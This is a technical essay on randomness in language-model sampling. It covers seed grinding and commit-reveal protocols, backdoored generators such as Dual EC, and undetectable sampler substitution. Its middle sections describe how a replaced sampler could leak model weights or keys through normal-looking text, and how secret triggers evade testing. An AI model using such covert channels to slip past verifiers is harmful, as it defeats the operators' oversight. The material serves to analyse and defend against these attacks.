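Alich and colleagues recommend cryptographic generators wherever a program needs randomness, because applications that seemed harmless often turn out to have security requirements. Some programming languages already use such generators by default. *Randompack* (2026) lists ChaCha8 for Go and ChaCha12 for Rust, both based on the ChaCha cipher. These defaults don't prove that the same generators would be fast on a GPU. An operator who wants to keep Philox for speed could use a cryptographic generator only to create a new Philox key for each request. An attacker who recovered one key would then learn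 only that request's draws.

### Grinding

Seed grinding means trying many valid seeds and keeping one whose output suits the person choosing. Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the model would approve a certain weak application with a probability of 1 percent. An employee who can pick the seed tries 300 of them. The chance that at least one produces an approval is

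1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If the decision is the first token of the answer, the employee needs to run the model only once. The probabilities for the first token don't depend on the seed, so the employee can reuse them and rerun only the generator and the sampler for each seed, which takes almost no time. Grinding seeds for a whole paragraph takes more computation, because different early tokens change the probabilities of later ones.

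The result passes a replay check because the seed is valid and does produce the approval. Examining the seeds alone reveals little, since the seeds that approve one application are scattered across the whole range and differ from those that approve another. The best evidence is a record of the other seeds the employee tried, if the system kept one. Otherwise an auditor has to look at many decisions together. With honestly chosen seeds, ten approvals in a row, each with a probability of 1 percent, would happen once in 10^20 attempts.

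Rinberg and colleagues state that their defence depends on ruling out such manipulation. Their system replays a model's answers to catch an attacker who has taken over the inference server and is smuggling out the model's weights inside ordinary responses. It assumes that a trusted cryptographic generator produces the randomness, that each random value belongs to a particular request, and that the attacker can't choose or influence it. The attacker also can't steer the result through settings such as temperature, and can't restart until a convenient draw appears, because the system limits and records retries. Without this assumption, they write, the verifier's guarantees "degrade sharply".

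But their paper is inconsistent on this point. The general threat model lets outside attackers set the random seeds of their own queries, while the appendix rules out any influence on the seed. In the formal security game, the system picks a random seed and then shows it to the attacker, so the proofs cover an attacker who knows the seed but not one who chose it.

Limiting retries reduces grinding but doesn't prevent it. Four attempts still raise the weak loan's chance of approval from 1 percent to 3.9 percent.

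### Protocols that fix the seed in advance

A stronger defence is to settle the seed before anyone who could benefit can see what it produces. The simplest way is to calculate it from a secret key and a request number:

seed = HMAC(K, request number)

A trusted service holds K, numbers the requests in order and sends each seed to the sampler. Rinberg and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which a secure hash function combines a random key with a long initial seed. They also suggest including the prompt and all the tokens so far in the hash, so that the draw for each token depends on the text before it. In the strictest version, the key never leaves a trusted system, and the inference server has to get the randomness for each token from that system. Rinberg and colleagues expect these steps to add little overhead compared with running the model.

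Everyone has to trust the keeper of K, who can compute the seed for any future request number and save a favourable one for a friend, or try 300 keys and install the one that gives the seeds they want. Users without K can still grind by resubmitting a prompt, since each new request number gives them a new seed. The service could instead calculate the seed from the user's account and prompt, so that identical requests always get the same seed. But adding a space to the prompt would change the seed, so the service would still have to count retries.

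#### Commit then reveal

An operator can also prove to a client that it didn't change the seed after reading the prompt:

1. The operator picks a seed s and a long random number r, and sends the client the hash of both, H(s, r). This is the commitment.
2. The client sends the prompt.
3. The operator generates the answer with the seed s and sends it.
4. The operator reveals s and r. The client checks that they match the hash, and can replay the answer.

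The number r stops the client from finding a short seed by hashing every possibility. The client still has to trust the operator to choose s at random. If the operator can guess the prompt, perhaps because it comes from a public benchmark, it can try many values of s before step 1 and keep one that gives the answer it wants. It can also discard an answer it doesn't like in step 3, claim that the server crashed, and start again with a new commitment.

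An operator who has committed only to a seed could still try several library versions, GPU types or top-p values and keep the most convenient result. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, compared the Mersenne Twister and Philox in four Python libraries with the original algorithms. They found that even identical internal states don't always give identical numbers, and that PyTorch's Philox can't exactly reproduce the original's output. vLLM promises reproducible results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version. The commitment should therefore cover the library versions, GPU type and top-p value as well as the seed and the model.

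#### Joint coin-flipping

The client can prevent the operator from grinding in advance by sending its own random number b with the prompt in step 2. The operator then uses H(s, b) as the seed. Each party has to fix its number without knowing the other's, so the seed is unpredictable if either of them chose honestly.

The operator still sees the answer first and can pretend that the server crashed to get a new draw. Doing this once raises the chance of a 1 percent outcome to nearly 2 percent. Requiring a restarted request to use the same s and b makes a false crash pointless. The client could also grind by submitting the same prompt in new sessions, so the operator has to limit those.

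Joint coin-flipping protects the client and the operator from each other, but it doesn't protect a third party if the two work together. In the scenario Rinberg and colleagues study, a thief may control both the inference server and the outside account that sends it queries. The thief would then know s before choosing b and could grind b. To prevent this, one of the two numbers has to come from a machine the thief doesn't control, such as the separate server that passes messages between users and the model.

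#### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) works like the keyed hash above, except that outsiders can check the result without learning the secret key. The operator publishes a public key and uses the matching secret key to compute a seed and a proof from the request number. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the seed is correct. For a given key and request number only one seed will pass, so the operator can't substitute another. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) mentions that VRFs are already used in online lotteries and to choose leaders in some blockchain systems.

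The operator can still work out the seeds for future request numbers. It could grind by trying many secret keys before publishing a public one, or by choosing which number to give to which request. Adding a random number from the client to the function's input prevents both, if the client sends it after the operator has published the key. Retries need a limit here too, because every new input produces a new seed. *Verifiable Random Sampling* points out that a client who receives a random value over the internet can't normally tell whether it came from the claimed physical source or the provider computed it beforehand. A VRF doesn't solve this problem, because it proves only that the operator did the calculation correctly.

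#### Public beacons

A public beacon is a service that publishes a new random value at fixed times. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme from the beacon project of NIST, the US standards institute, for choosing what to audit. The auditor first publishes a statement S, waits for a later beacon value R, and uses H(S, R) as the seed. Election auditors similarly publish a list of ballots, then roll dice to decide which ones to inspect.

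For a language model, the statement would name the model, the prompts, the settings and the software. This scheme would suit the researchers in the previous section who label data with a model and might be tempted to try 20 seeds. They would have to trust the beacon's operator not to choose R or reveal it early, and a timestamping service to confirm that S came before R. A dishonest researcher could still publish 300 statements that differ by a comma and later mention only the one that worked, so a public register must also list every statement under its author's name. The paper's system, NoCherry, adds independent timestamps and receipts that people can check offline.

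Beacons don't suit chatbots. Users would have to wait for the next value, and because R is public, anyone who knew S and had the model could compute the answer, including any password in it.

#### Use in AI systems

Developers have begun to build such protocols into AI systems, though often to choose what to check rather than which token to write. NoCherry uses one to select which private records to reveal, and it mentions earlier work that applied commit-then-reveal to language models acting as judges. Rinberg and colleagues' keyed design deals with the token draws themselves.

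*VeriLLM* (2025) applies a commitment protocol to a network in which independent computers run a model together. Each computer publishes a single hash that summarises its intermediate results. The system hashes all of these together, and the outcome determines which results the auditors inspect. The paper argues that no participant can predict the inspection when it commits. But if the computers publish one after another, the last one already knows every other hash. It can prepare 300 slightly different sets of false results, calculate which inspection each would trigger, and publish the hash of a set that would escape detection. If a random inspection misses false results 1 percent of the time, this computer again has a 95 percent chance of success. The computers can prevent this by first exchanging commitments to their hashes and revealing the hashes only when every commitment is in, provided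 that none of them can back out and try again.

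## Can a generator or sampler be replaced without visible change?

Every protocol that fixes a seed in advance relies on the server computing its draws from that seed. An attacker who can change the server's software can prevent this by installing their own generator or sampler. Cryptographers call this algorithm substitution when the replacement behaves normally to observers but serves the attacker.

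Young and Yung (1996) founded the study of such attacks, which they called kleptography, in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*. A black box is a program or device whose users see only its inputs and outputs. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) later worked out what an attacker can achieve by substituting encryption code. In its definition, the substituted code takes the same inputs as the original, plus the attacker's secret key, and must reveal the users' data to the attacker without the users noticing. At minimum, every message must still decrypt normally. Ideally for the attacker, even a tester who knows the users' keys can't tell the new code's output from the old code's.

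One simple attack exploits the fact that many encryption schemes start each message with an unencrypted random number. The substituted code encrypts the user's key with the attacker's key and sends the result in place of that number. The result looks random to everyone else, but the attacker can decrypt it to get the user's key and then read the user's messages.

Bellare and colleagues attribute undetected replacement to random choices that nobody can verify. A specification may require a uniformly random number, but the program's output never shows whether it used one. A token sampler has the same weakness, because a draw of 0.62 selects "sofa" whether it came from thermal noise or from an attacker's formula.

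Their remedy is encryption in which each message has only one valid ciphertext at each point in the sequence. They prove that substituted code can't leak anything through such ciphertexts as long as all of them still decrypt. A sampler can imitate this by computing each draw from a key and a request number, which leaves only one correct token at each step. The proof doesn't cover leaks through timing or a stolen key. Colombo and Vizár (2025) prove that no encryption scheme can by itself withstand an attacker who both substitutes the algorithm and steals keys, though an attacker would need only the stolen key to defeat the sampler.

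### Dual EC

The best-known suspected backdoor in a random number generator was in Dual EC DRBG, which NIST standardised. *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) describes a widespread belief that the US National Security Agency put it there.

The generator does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. From its current state s, the generator computes the point sQ and outputs most of the bits of its x-coordinate. It then takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

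If whoever chose the points set P = dQ for some number d and kept d, they can recover sQ from one output by trying the 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator drops. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which is the next state, and from that they can compute every later output. They can't compute earlier outputs, and anyone who doesn't know d can't compute earlier or later ones.

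The cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. Companies used Dual EC anyway, and suspicion became widespread only after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. Researchers were still finding Dual EC in products years later, including Juniper's network equipment. A statistical test could detect a slight bias in the generator's output, but that bias was separate from the backdoor. Degabriele and colleagues cite earlier work that removes the bias by encoding the points differently, but anyone who knew d would still have the same advantage.

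Dual EC was dangerous in web encryption because the protocol, unlike a chatbot, sends some of the generator's raw output across the network.

Degabriele and colleagues distinguish a backdoor like this one from algorithm substitution, which affects one implementation. A backdoor in the published design affects every program that follows the design, so comparing a copy of Dual EC with the standard would not have revealed it.

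### Backdoors that survive fresh entropy

Many generators regularly mix new entropy into their state. Degabriele and colleagues show that this only partly locks out someone with a backdoor.

They first design a generator that takes in no fresh entropy and has a stronger backdoor than Dual EC's. The attacker can recover the initial state from a single output, and then compute every past and future output. Yet the generator is provably forward-secure, so someone who steals its current state but lacks the attacker's private key can't work out earlier outputs. In the simplest version, the generator outputs its current state, encrypted with the attacker's public key in a form that looks random, then updates the state with a function that only the attacker can reverse. Engineers who reverse-engineer the code can find the public key, but they can't predict outputs without the matching private key.

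When a generator of this kind is installed inside one that takes in fresh entropy, an attacker who sees one output can recover everything the generator produces between the last refresh and the next. A refresh therefore shuts the attacker out only until they see another output. A more elaborate design stores snapshots of its state from the last k refreshes and mixes encrypted copies of them into its output. With some probability, an attacker who sees one output can then also recover what the generator produced up to k refreshes earlier.

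Degabriele and colleagues also prove that the size of the generator's state limits how many earlier states an attacker can recover from one output, because the information has to be stored somewhere. A 2,560-bit state, for instance, can hold at most ten independent 256-bit snapshots. The researchers leave open whether a backdoor could predict outputs after a future refresh.

The most useful result for choosing a generator is the earlier finding that a backdoored generator is equivalent to a form of public-key encryption. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from the simpler components of ciphers such as ChaCha, so a generator made only of those components is less likely to have a backdoor in its design. An operator can use this result to choose a design, but not to check whether the server is running it.

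### Why the output can't expose a good replacement

An attacker who controls the code on one server doesn't need elliptic curves. They can use a pseudorandom function, a keyed function F_K that nobody without the key K can feasibly tell from a truly random one. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, state the definition as

|Pr[D accepts F_K] − Pr[D accepts f]| ≤ negl(λ)

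Here D is any efficient test that can query the function on inputs of its choice, f is a truly random function, and λ is the length of the key in bits. The term negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ.

It follows that no efficient test of the text can detect a sampler that gets its draws from F_K:

1. An honest sampler takes a new uniform draw for each token. The replacement computes the draw as F_K(n, t), where n is a number unique to the request and t is the token's position in the answer. Nothing else changes.
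2. Suppose someone has an efficient test that reads answers to prompts of their choice and can tell the two samplers apart noticeably better than by guessing.
3. Hand this person a sealed box that contains either F_K or a truly random function. They run the language model themselves and get every draw from the box.
4. If the box contains the random function, the answers follow exactly the same distribution as the honest sampler's, because no pair (n, t) occurs twice and so every draw is new. If the box contains F_K, the answers are exactly the replacement's.
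5. The test therefore reveals what is in the box. But the definition of a pseudorandom function rules this out, so the test can't exist.

*Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) contains the same proof for a watermark that uses inverse-transform sampling. *SoK* (2024), a survey, adds that no efficient measure of quality can score the replacement's text differently, because such a measure would be an efficient test for detecting the replacement, which is ruled out.

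Collecting more data doesn't help the tester at any realistic volume. But the proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also covers only a tester who sees the text and doesn't have the key K, so it doesn't rule out detection by someone who times the server, reads its memory or finds the key.

A replacement of this kind lets the attacker predict the draws, but it doesn't favour any particular answer. If the attacker made the model recommend one brand more often, a tester could detect this by counting the recommendations. Some steering is still invisible. Christ and colleagues begin with a simple scheme that generates whole answers until the keyed function turns one into a string of b zeros, which takes 2^b attempts on average. They show that nobody without the key can notice this selection, provided that every possible answer is sufficiently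 improbable.

A malicious sampler could use the same method to leak a secret. It would generate answers until the function turned one into the next 8 bits of an encryption key, for example, instead of zeros. This would take 256 attempts per answer on average, and 32 answers would leak a 256-bit key. The text would look normal, but the operator might notice that each answer used 256 times the usual computing power. Leaking one bit per answer would take only two attempts on average.

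### A harmless replacement: the undetectable watermark

Christ and colleagues use a secretly keyed sampler for the legitimate purpose of letting a company that holds the key K recognise its model's text later. Users can't tell the resulting answers from the original model's.

Their main scheme writes each token as a string of bits, 17 of them for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. If the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, the sampler writes 1 when the keyed draw u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model. It recomputes each u from the key and adds ln(1/u) to a score for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0.

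In text that has nothing to do with the key, each bit scores 1 on average. In watermarked text, it scores

1 + H ln 2

where H is the bit's entropy under the model. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 scores 1.69, while a bit that the model was certain of scores 1 with or without the watermark. The company therefore can't recognise an answer that had only one plausible wording. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) likewise treats some entropy as a requirement for any watermark that is both undetectable and robust.

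At the toy model's 1.6 bits of entropy per token, a 500-token answer is encoded as 8,500 binary digits and scores about 550 above the average for ordinary text. Ordinary scores at that length have a standard deviation of about 92, so the answer is about six standard deviations above average. The detector that Christ and colleagues analyse is much stricter, because they want false alarms to be practically impossible. With λ = 128, it would need more than 200,000 tokens of such text.

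The watermark also has to avoid using the same input to F_K twice. If the draws depended only on a bit's position, a user could expose the watermark by repeating a prompt. Christ and colleagues therefore generate the start of each answer with true randomness, until the surprisals of its bits add up to λ, and include this opening in the input for all later draws. For the toy model and λ = 128, the opening would be about 80 tokens long. Two answers will almost never share such an opening. If an answer's total surprisal never reaches λ, the answer gets no watermark. An earlier scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson appears to lack this protection. As Christ and colleagues understand it, his watermark stays hidden only while no two answers share a passage of a certain length.

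An attacker who only wants to predict the draws has an easier task than the company. They don't have to recognise the text afterwards, so the attack works however little entropy the text has, and a simple request counter can keep the inputs from repeating. But in both cases the server needs K to compute the draws, and anyone who obtains K can use the detector to tell the replacement from the original.

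### An attack on watermarks

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You et al., 27 May 2026) claims that its attack steered a watermarked model's text without triggering any of six statistical detectors, and reports that the watermark became up to 2.42 times stronger. If this were right, replacing a generator would do more than the proof above allows. The paper's description of the method and its figures don't support such a strong conclusion.

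The watermarks they attacked are simpler than Christ's. In KGW, a secret key and the recent text determine which half of the vocabulary is "green", and the sampler adds 2 to the logits of green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens in a text. Unigram uses one fixed green list, and DipMark is designed to preserve the model's distribution. The detector outputs a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the number expected by chance.

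The attacker picks a set of target words, in this case financial terms. At each step, there is a 30 percent chance that the attack multiplies the probability of every target token by 10 and rescales the distribution before sampling. In the toy model, boosting "roof" this way would raise its probability from 5 to 34 percent at the steps where the boost applies, and to about 14 percent on average across all steps.

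This changes the output distribution, so the indistinguishability proof doesn't apply. The stated threat model gives the attacker control of only the random numbers, but the published algorithm also reads and rewrites the model's probabilities, which requires replacing the sampler as well as the generator.

You et al. tested a "blind" attacker, who doesn't know the watermark key, and an "aware" attacker, who does. The aware attacker boosts a target word only when it is green. Each test generated 2,000 tokens from each of three finance prompts.

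| Watermark | Model | z-score, blind attack | z-score, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Qwen2-7B | 26.29 | 55.61 |
| KGW | Llama-3-8B, medical version | 40.37 | 42.42 |
| KGW | BioMistral-7B | 51.65 | 70.02 |
| Unigram | Qwen2-7B | 66.12 | 71.69 |
| DipMark | Qwen2-7B | 23.26 | 40.16 |

Qwen2 with KGW scored 22.99 without an attack, and dividing 55.61 by 22.99 gives the ratio of 2.42. You et al. also divide the other scores by 22.99, even though those scores come from different models and watermarks, so the resulting ratios are of little use for measuring how much the attack changed each score.

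Their theory predicts no increase. They argue that the target words are unrelated to the secret green list, so boosting them should leave the share of green tokens about the same. This argument can't apply to the aware attacker, who deliberately picks green words and so should raise the score. It does apply to the blind attacker, yet in a separate test with a weaker KGW watermark, the blind attack raised the score from 3.71 to 11.67.

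Some of the scores are also too high to be what You and colleagues say they are. When half the vocabulary is green and a fraction g of n tokens turn out green, the standard formula gives

z = (2g − 1)√n

If all 2,000 tokens were green, the score would be only 44.7, but three of the six KGW scores in the table are higher. Such scores would be possible if You and colleagues had pooled the three prompts into one text of 6,000 tokens, but they describe the scores as averages. They also report that 78.9 percent of tokens were green in the run that scored 55.61. At that percentage, the formula gives a score of 25.9 for 2,000 tokens and 44.8 for 6,000.

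The clean detector results may come from a different run than the strongest effects. In the text on the six detectors, the aware attack raises the z-score from 22.03 to 25.55, or 16 percent, but the table of the same results lists the 2.42-fold increase. For the blind attack, the watermark's score falls by seven-eighths in the text but rises by 14 percent in the table. You and colleagues say that the stated settings (a tenfold boost, 30 percent of the time) produced both the strongest effects and the clean detector results. But target words rose from 22.1 to 61.5 percent of the text. A boost applied at 30 percent of steps would have raised the share to only about 45 percent, even if it produced a target word every time, unless early target words made later ones more likely. The paper also mentions a 50-fold boost applied 70 percent of the time, which could explain the higher figure. You and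 colleagues say this stronger attack also escaped detection, but they don't give its detector readings.

Word counts alone would have exposed an attack of that size, because the number of target words in 2,000 tokens would have risen from about 440 to 1,230. None of the six detectors looks for particular words; they measure general properties such as repetition and predictability. The defender would have to guess which words to count, or compare the frequencies of all words with those from a trusted copy of the model. A company that holds the watermark key has an easier check, since a watermark score that suddenly doubles is as suspicious as one that vanishes. The attack also seeds its generator with 42 every time, so repeating a prompt would reveal it.

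The proposed defence raises similar doubts. You et al. report that a quantum random number generator brought the z-score back to 21.65, with 46 percent of tokens green, but the formula gives a negative score when fewer than half the tokens are green. It is also unclear why the defence should work. If the malicious code still multiplies the probability of "roof" by 10, perfectly random draws will select "roof" too often. The aware attacker doesn't need to predict the sampler's draws either, because the green list depends on the key and the recent text.

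### Known-answer tests and secret triggers

An operator can't detect a well-made replacement from the text, so they have to examine the code. The quickest way is a known-answer test, which runs the code on a fixed input and compares the result with the correct one. For example, the C++ standard specifies that the 10,000th output of the Mersenne Twister from its default seed is 4,123,659,995. To test a sampler, the operator can give it the toy model's probabilities and check that it returns "mat" for a draw of 0.54 and "sofa" for a draw of 0.56.

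Running a handful of such cases takes less than a second and will catch code that always computes something else, such as F_K installed in place of Philox. But a known-answer test can't check a request to the operating system for a random seed, because no particular seed is the correct answer. An attacker could leave the generator alone and replace the function that fetches its seed. The generator would then pass every test while working from seeds that the attacker can compute.

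Code can also behave correctly until it receives a secret signal. *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering, 2015) used this idea to challenge Bellare and colleagues' defence. The proof for that defence assumes that messages encrypted by the substituted code always decrypt. An attacker who accepts a tiny risk of decryption failure can use code that leaks the key only after receiving an input that almost nobody else would supply. *Subverting Decryption in AEAD* (Armour and Poettering) extends substitution attacks to decryption code, where a hard-to-guess trigger again makes detection practically impossible.

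If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a billion random tests have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of hitting it. Samplers often receive the preceding tokens to penalise repetition, so an attacker could send the trigger inside an ordinary prompt.

In *Cliptography*, Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) study how much of this a tester, or watchdog, can prevent. An offline watchdog tests the code before anyone uses it, and misses the trigger because it would have to guess what the trigger is. An online watchdog also sees the inputs and outputs of real use, so it sees the trigger arrive and can raise an alarm if the code then does something wrong.

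An online watchdog can verify a sampler's choice of token only if it can determine the correct one. With an agreed seed, it can compute that token. When the draws come from a physical source, any token that the filters allow is possible, so the watchdog can at most detect that a very improbable one appeared. If the replacement only makes the draws predictable, the proof that readers of the text cannot detect the change also applies to the online watchdog.

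An operator can block some triggers by choosing a secret number after the code is installed and hashing it together with the generator's input. The attacker then can't feed the trigger to the generator. The sampler is harder to protect this way because it needs the model's actual probabilities.

### Signed builds, reproducible builds and attestation

An operator can check that the code is the code the publisher released, instead of testing what it does. With code signing, the publisher signs the finished program, and the operator's machine refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. This catches changes made after signing but, as You and colleagues point out, not a backdoor that was already there when the publisher built the program. They cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and the company signed the result.

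Reproducible builds close part of this gap. Several people compile the same source code independently and check that the resulting files are identical, bit for bit. If the publisher's file differs from everyone else's, someone has altered it or the build process isn't reproducible. A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, though that code may itself be malicious. Bellare and colleagues doubt that public source code is enough protection, because cryptographic libraries are complex and few experts review them. They also warn that a corrupted compiler can add an attack to clean code. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, their files will still match, so at least one of them should check the output of a different compiler.

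These checks establish what the publisher released, but a server may be running something else. Attestation deals with this:

1. As the machine starts, trusted hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before loading it.
2. A remote client or auditor sends a fresh random number, which prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the hashes together with this number, using a key that the server's operator can't extract.
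4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved programs.

Installing a different sampler changes the sampler's hash even if the output looks ordinary, so an auditor can detect the change without examining any output. But the auditor must trust the hardware's manufacturer and have a list of approved programs that someone has examined. The hashes must also cover everything that can affect the draws, including configuration files and add-ons. Python programs can replace their own functions while they run, so an add-on that wasn't hashed could redirect the sampler's requests for random numbers after the machine has passed the check.

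Even a complete attestation covers only the software. It can confirm that approved code reads its seeds from a hardware entropy source, but the hashes will not change if that source starts producing mostly zeros.

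## How do entropy sources become biased or wear out, and what do health tests catch?

A server that passes attestation can still produce predictable draws if its noise circuit fails. Heat, age, design faults or an attacker can cause such a failure. Chip makers therefore build in health tests, simple continuous checks on a source's raw output that raise an alarm when the source fails badly.

### How a noise circuit fails

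Many chips get their randomness from ring oscillators, which are loops of an odd number of inverters. Each inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so the signal in the loop keeps switching. Thermal noise makes each switch slightly early or late. These timing errors, called jitter, accumulate, so a circuit that samples the ring after a while gets a bit that nobody can predict.

The source becomes biased if the signal spends longer at one value than at the other. If it is high for 55 percent of each cycle, 55 percent of the sampled bits are 1s, and a program that builds its draws directly from those bits gets large draws more often. In the toy model, "mat", which has the slice from 0 to 0.55, falls from 55 to 49 percent, and "roof", at the top of the range, rises from 5 to 8 percent. If the program uses the bits as a seed, the bias is nearly harmless, because 256 of them still have about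 221 bits of min-entropy.

A source can also lose entropy because its jitter shrinks. *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators* (Markettos and Moore, 2009) uses formulas in which jitter grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, so cooling a chip from 27 °C to −23 °C would reduce jitter by about 9 percent, other things being equal. The ring's frequency depends on the supply voltage and on the voltage at which its transistors switch, which drifts as they age. These changes are gradual, but a broken connection can suddenly leave the output stuck at one value.

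NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B, 2018), the US standard for entropy sources, lists temperature, humidity and electric fields as causes of unexpected behaviour. Manufacturers have to state the operating conditions in which their source works, and its entropy should stay similar across those conditions.

### Injected interference

An attacker can deliberately remove the jitter. A ring oscillator tends to synchronize with a steady outside signal of a suitable frequency. Generators often compare two rings and take their randomness from the difference in timing. If both rings synchronize with the same outside signal, that difference almost disappears.

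Markettos and Moore added a half-volt wave to the 5-volt power supply of a security chip of a type used in cash machines. When the wave's frequency was about 1.8 MHz, the chip's random bits turned into blocks of 15 alternating 0s and 1s, with a few bits still flipping unpredictably. To guess a 64-bit number, an attacker would need the starting point of the block (15 possibilities) and the positions of the flipped bits (about 220 possibilities), or about 3,300 combinations in total. A 32-bit number had about 225 combinations. These are rough estimates from a short sample, but even ten times as many combinations would be easy to search. If llama.cpp took its 32-bit seed from this chip, an attacker could find it in a few hundred guesses instead of 4.3 billion.

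The chip reported no fault. A British bank card from 2004 also reported no fault and kept processing payments while Markettos and Moore interfered with it. The card's output showed no visible pattern but failed 160 of 188 statistical tests, compared with one before the attack.

These attacks required a wire to the power supply. *Electromagnetic Attacks on Ring Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generator* describes a later attack that needs no contact and strongly affects a generator with fifty rings. An attacker still has to get close to the chip, so in a data centre the most likely attacker is an insider or a supplier.

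### Zeros marked as success

Programs on AMD and Intel processors can request random bits with the RDSEED instruction, which returns a number and a flag indicating success or failure. In October 2025, AMD's bulletin *RDSEED Failure on AMD "Zen 5" Processors* confirmed that this instruction could return 0 far too often while signalling success. The fault affects the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction, but not the 64-bit form, on products that include AMD's EPYC 9005 server processors. AMD rates the fault as high severity and warns that an attacker with access to the machine could influence the values.

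AMD doesn't say how often the false zeros occur. Suppose it was one read in ten. A program that used a single 32-bit read as its seed would then start from seed 0 a tenth of the time, for a min-entropy of 3.3 bits. A program that joined eight reads into a 256-bit seed would get all zeros once in 100 million attempts, so its min-entropy would be 27 bits, or less if the false zeros came in bursts. The operating system's pool offers some protection because it also collects noise from other sources.

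A health test on the raw noise may not catch this fault. AMD describes it as a possible misclassification of failure as success, which suggests that the chip misreported a failed request and that the noise source itself may have been working. The program that receives the numbers can catch the fault more easily by counting zeros. A healthy source returns a 32-bit zero once in 4.3 billion reads on average, so two zeros in a million reads would occur by chance about once in 37 million such runs.

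AMD scheduled most of its fixes for release between October and December 2025. Until an operator installs them, programs can use the 64-bit form, avoid RDSEED, or treat every zero as a failure and retry. Rejecting zeros excludes only one of 4.3 billion legitimate values.

### The two continuous tests

NIST approves two tests that run as long as the source does. Both depend on H, the min-entropy the manufacturer claims per sample, and α, the false-alarm probability the manufacturer accepts.

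The repetition count test looks for a source that is stuck on one value:

1. Store the first sample and set a counter to 1.
2. Take the next sample. If it equals the stored one, add 1 to the counter, and raise an alarm if the counter has reached the cutoff C.
3. If it differs, store the new sample in place of the old one and set the counter back to 1.
4. Return to step 2.

After the first sample, each further one matches it with a probability of at most 2^−H, so a run of C identical samples has a probability of at most 2^(−H(C−1)). Setting this equal to α and rounding up gives the cutoff:

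C = 1 + ⌈−log2(α) / H⌉

For H = 1 and α = 2^−20, about one in a million, C is 21.

The adaptive proportion test looks for a value that has become too common:

1. Take a sample and set a counter to 1.
2. Compare the next 1,023 samples with it, adding 1 to the counter for each match. Raise an alarm if the counter reaches the cutoff C.
3. Start again with a new sample.

The window is 1,024 samples for sources that produce single bits and 512 for sources with more than two possible values. The cutoff is the smallest count that a healthy source reaches with probability at most α. For H = 1 and α = 2^−20, NIST's table gives a cutoff of 589, which is 4.8 standard deviations above the expected count of 512.

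The table below shows how the tests perform with these cutoffs on a source producing a million bits per second. The figures follow from the binomial distribution and assume independent bits, except in the last two rows.

| Source | Average time to an alarm, repetition count | Average time to an alarm, adaptive proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal bits (false alarms) | 2 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 52 percent 1s | 1.6 seconds | 8 seconds |
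| 55 percent 1s | 0.6 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Stuck at one value | 21 microseconds | less than 2 milliseconds |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on | never | never |

The adaptive proportion test detects a 55/45 bias toward 1s quickly, but usually not in the first window. It can detect an excess of 1s only in a window that begins with a 1, and about 6 percent of those windows contain enough 1s to reach the cutoff of 589. Roughly 3 percent of all windows therefore raise an alarm, and the test takes about 31 windows on average, or 31,000 bits, to detect the bias.

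A false alarm every two seconds would make the repetition count test useless, since operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms. NIST recommends an α between 2^−20 and 2^−40, and allows smaller values. At 2^−40 the cutoff rises to 41, and ideal bits cause a false alarm about every 25 days. An operator with a thousand such sources would still get one every 37 minutes. A smaller α also makes the tests slower to detect faults. For the adaptive proportion test, the cutoff rises to about 625, and the 55/45 bias goes undetected for half a minute instead of a thirtieth of a second.

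A larger window can make the adaptive proportion test more powerful but may also make it slower to raise an alarm (Hill, *The SP800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*).

The tests can also miss a serious loss of entropy when the samples have many possible values. In NIST's example, a source is claimed to provide 8 bits of min-entropy per sample, and its repetition count test has a cutoff of six repetitions. If a fault makes each sample match the previous one with a probability of 1/16, the source has only 4 bits left, but the test would need about a million samples to raise an alarm.

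The last row of the table is more worrying because a source that alternates between 0 and 1 has no entropy but passes both tests. It never repeats a bit, and it produces each value exactly half the time. Markettos and Moore forced a similar pattern on the security chip. A stream of 15-bit alternating blocks contains 53 percent of one value, or about 546 in a window of 1,024, and has no runs longer than two apart from the flipped bits. If the chip's raw noise looked like its output, it would have passed both tests. The tests are better at catching a mild bias that barely weakens a seed than an attack that leaves the seed with a few hundred possible values.

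For this reason, NIST also requires manufacturers to add tests for the ways they know or suspect their source might fail, and gives an alternating output as an example. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, runs four tests on raw noise: NIST's two, a bucket test and a Markov test. The Markov test examines how each value depends on the one before it, so it would catch an alternating output.

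A manufacturer that claims a lower entropy per sample, H, reduces false alarms but also makes its health tests tolerate more bias. If H is 0.2, the adaptive proportion cutoff rises to 941, so the source can produce the same bit about 87 percent of the time with little risk of an alarm. An operator should therefore check H before relying on a source that has never raised an alarm.

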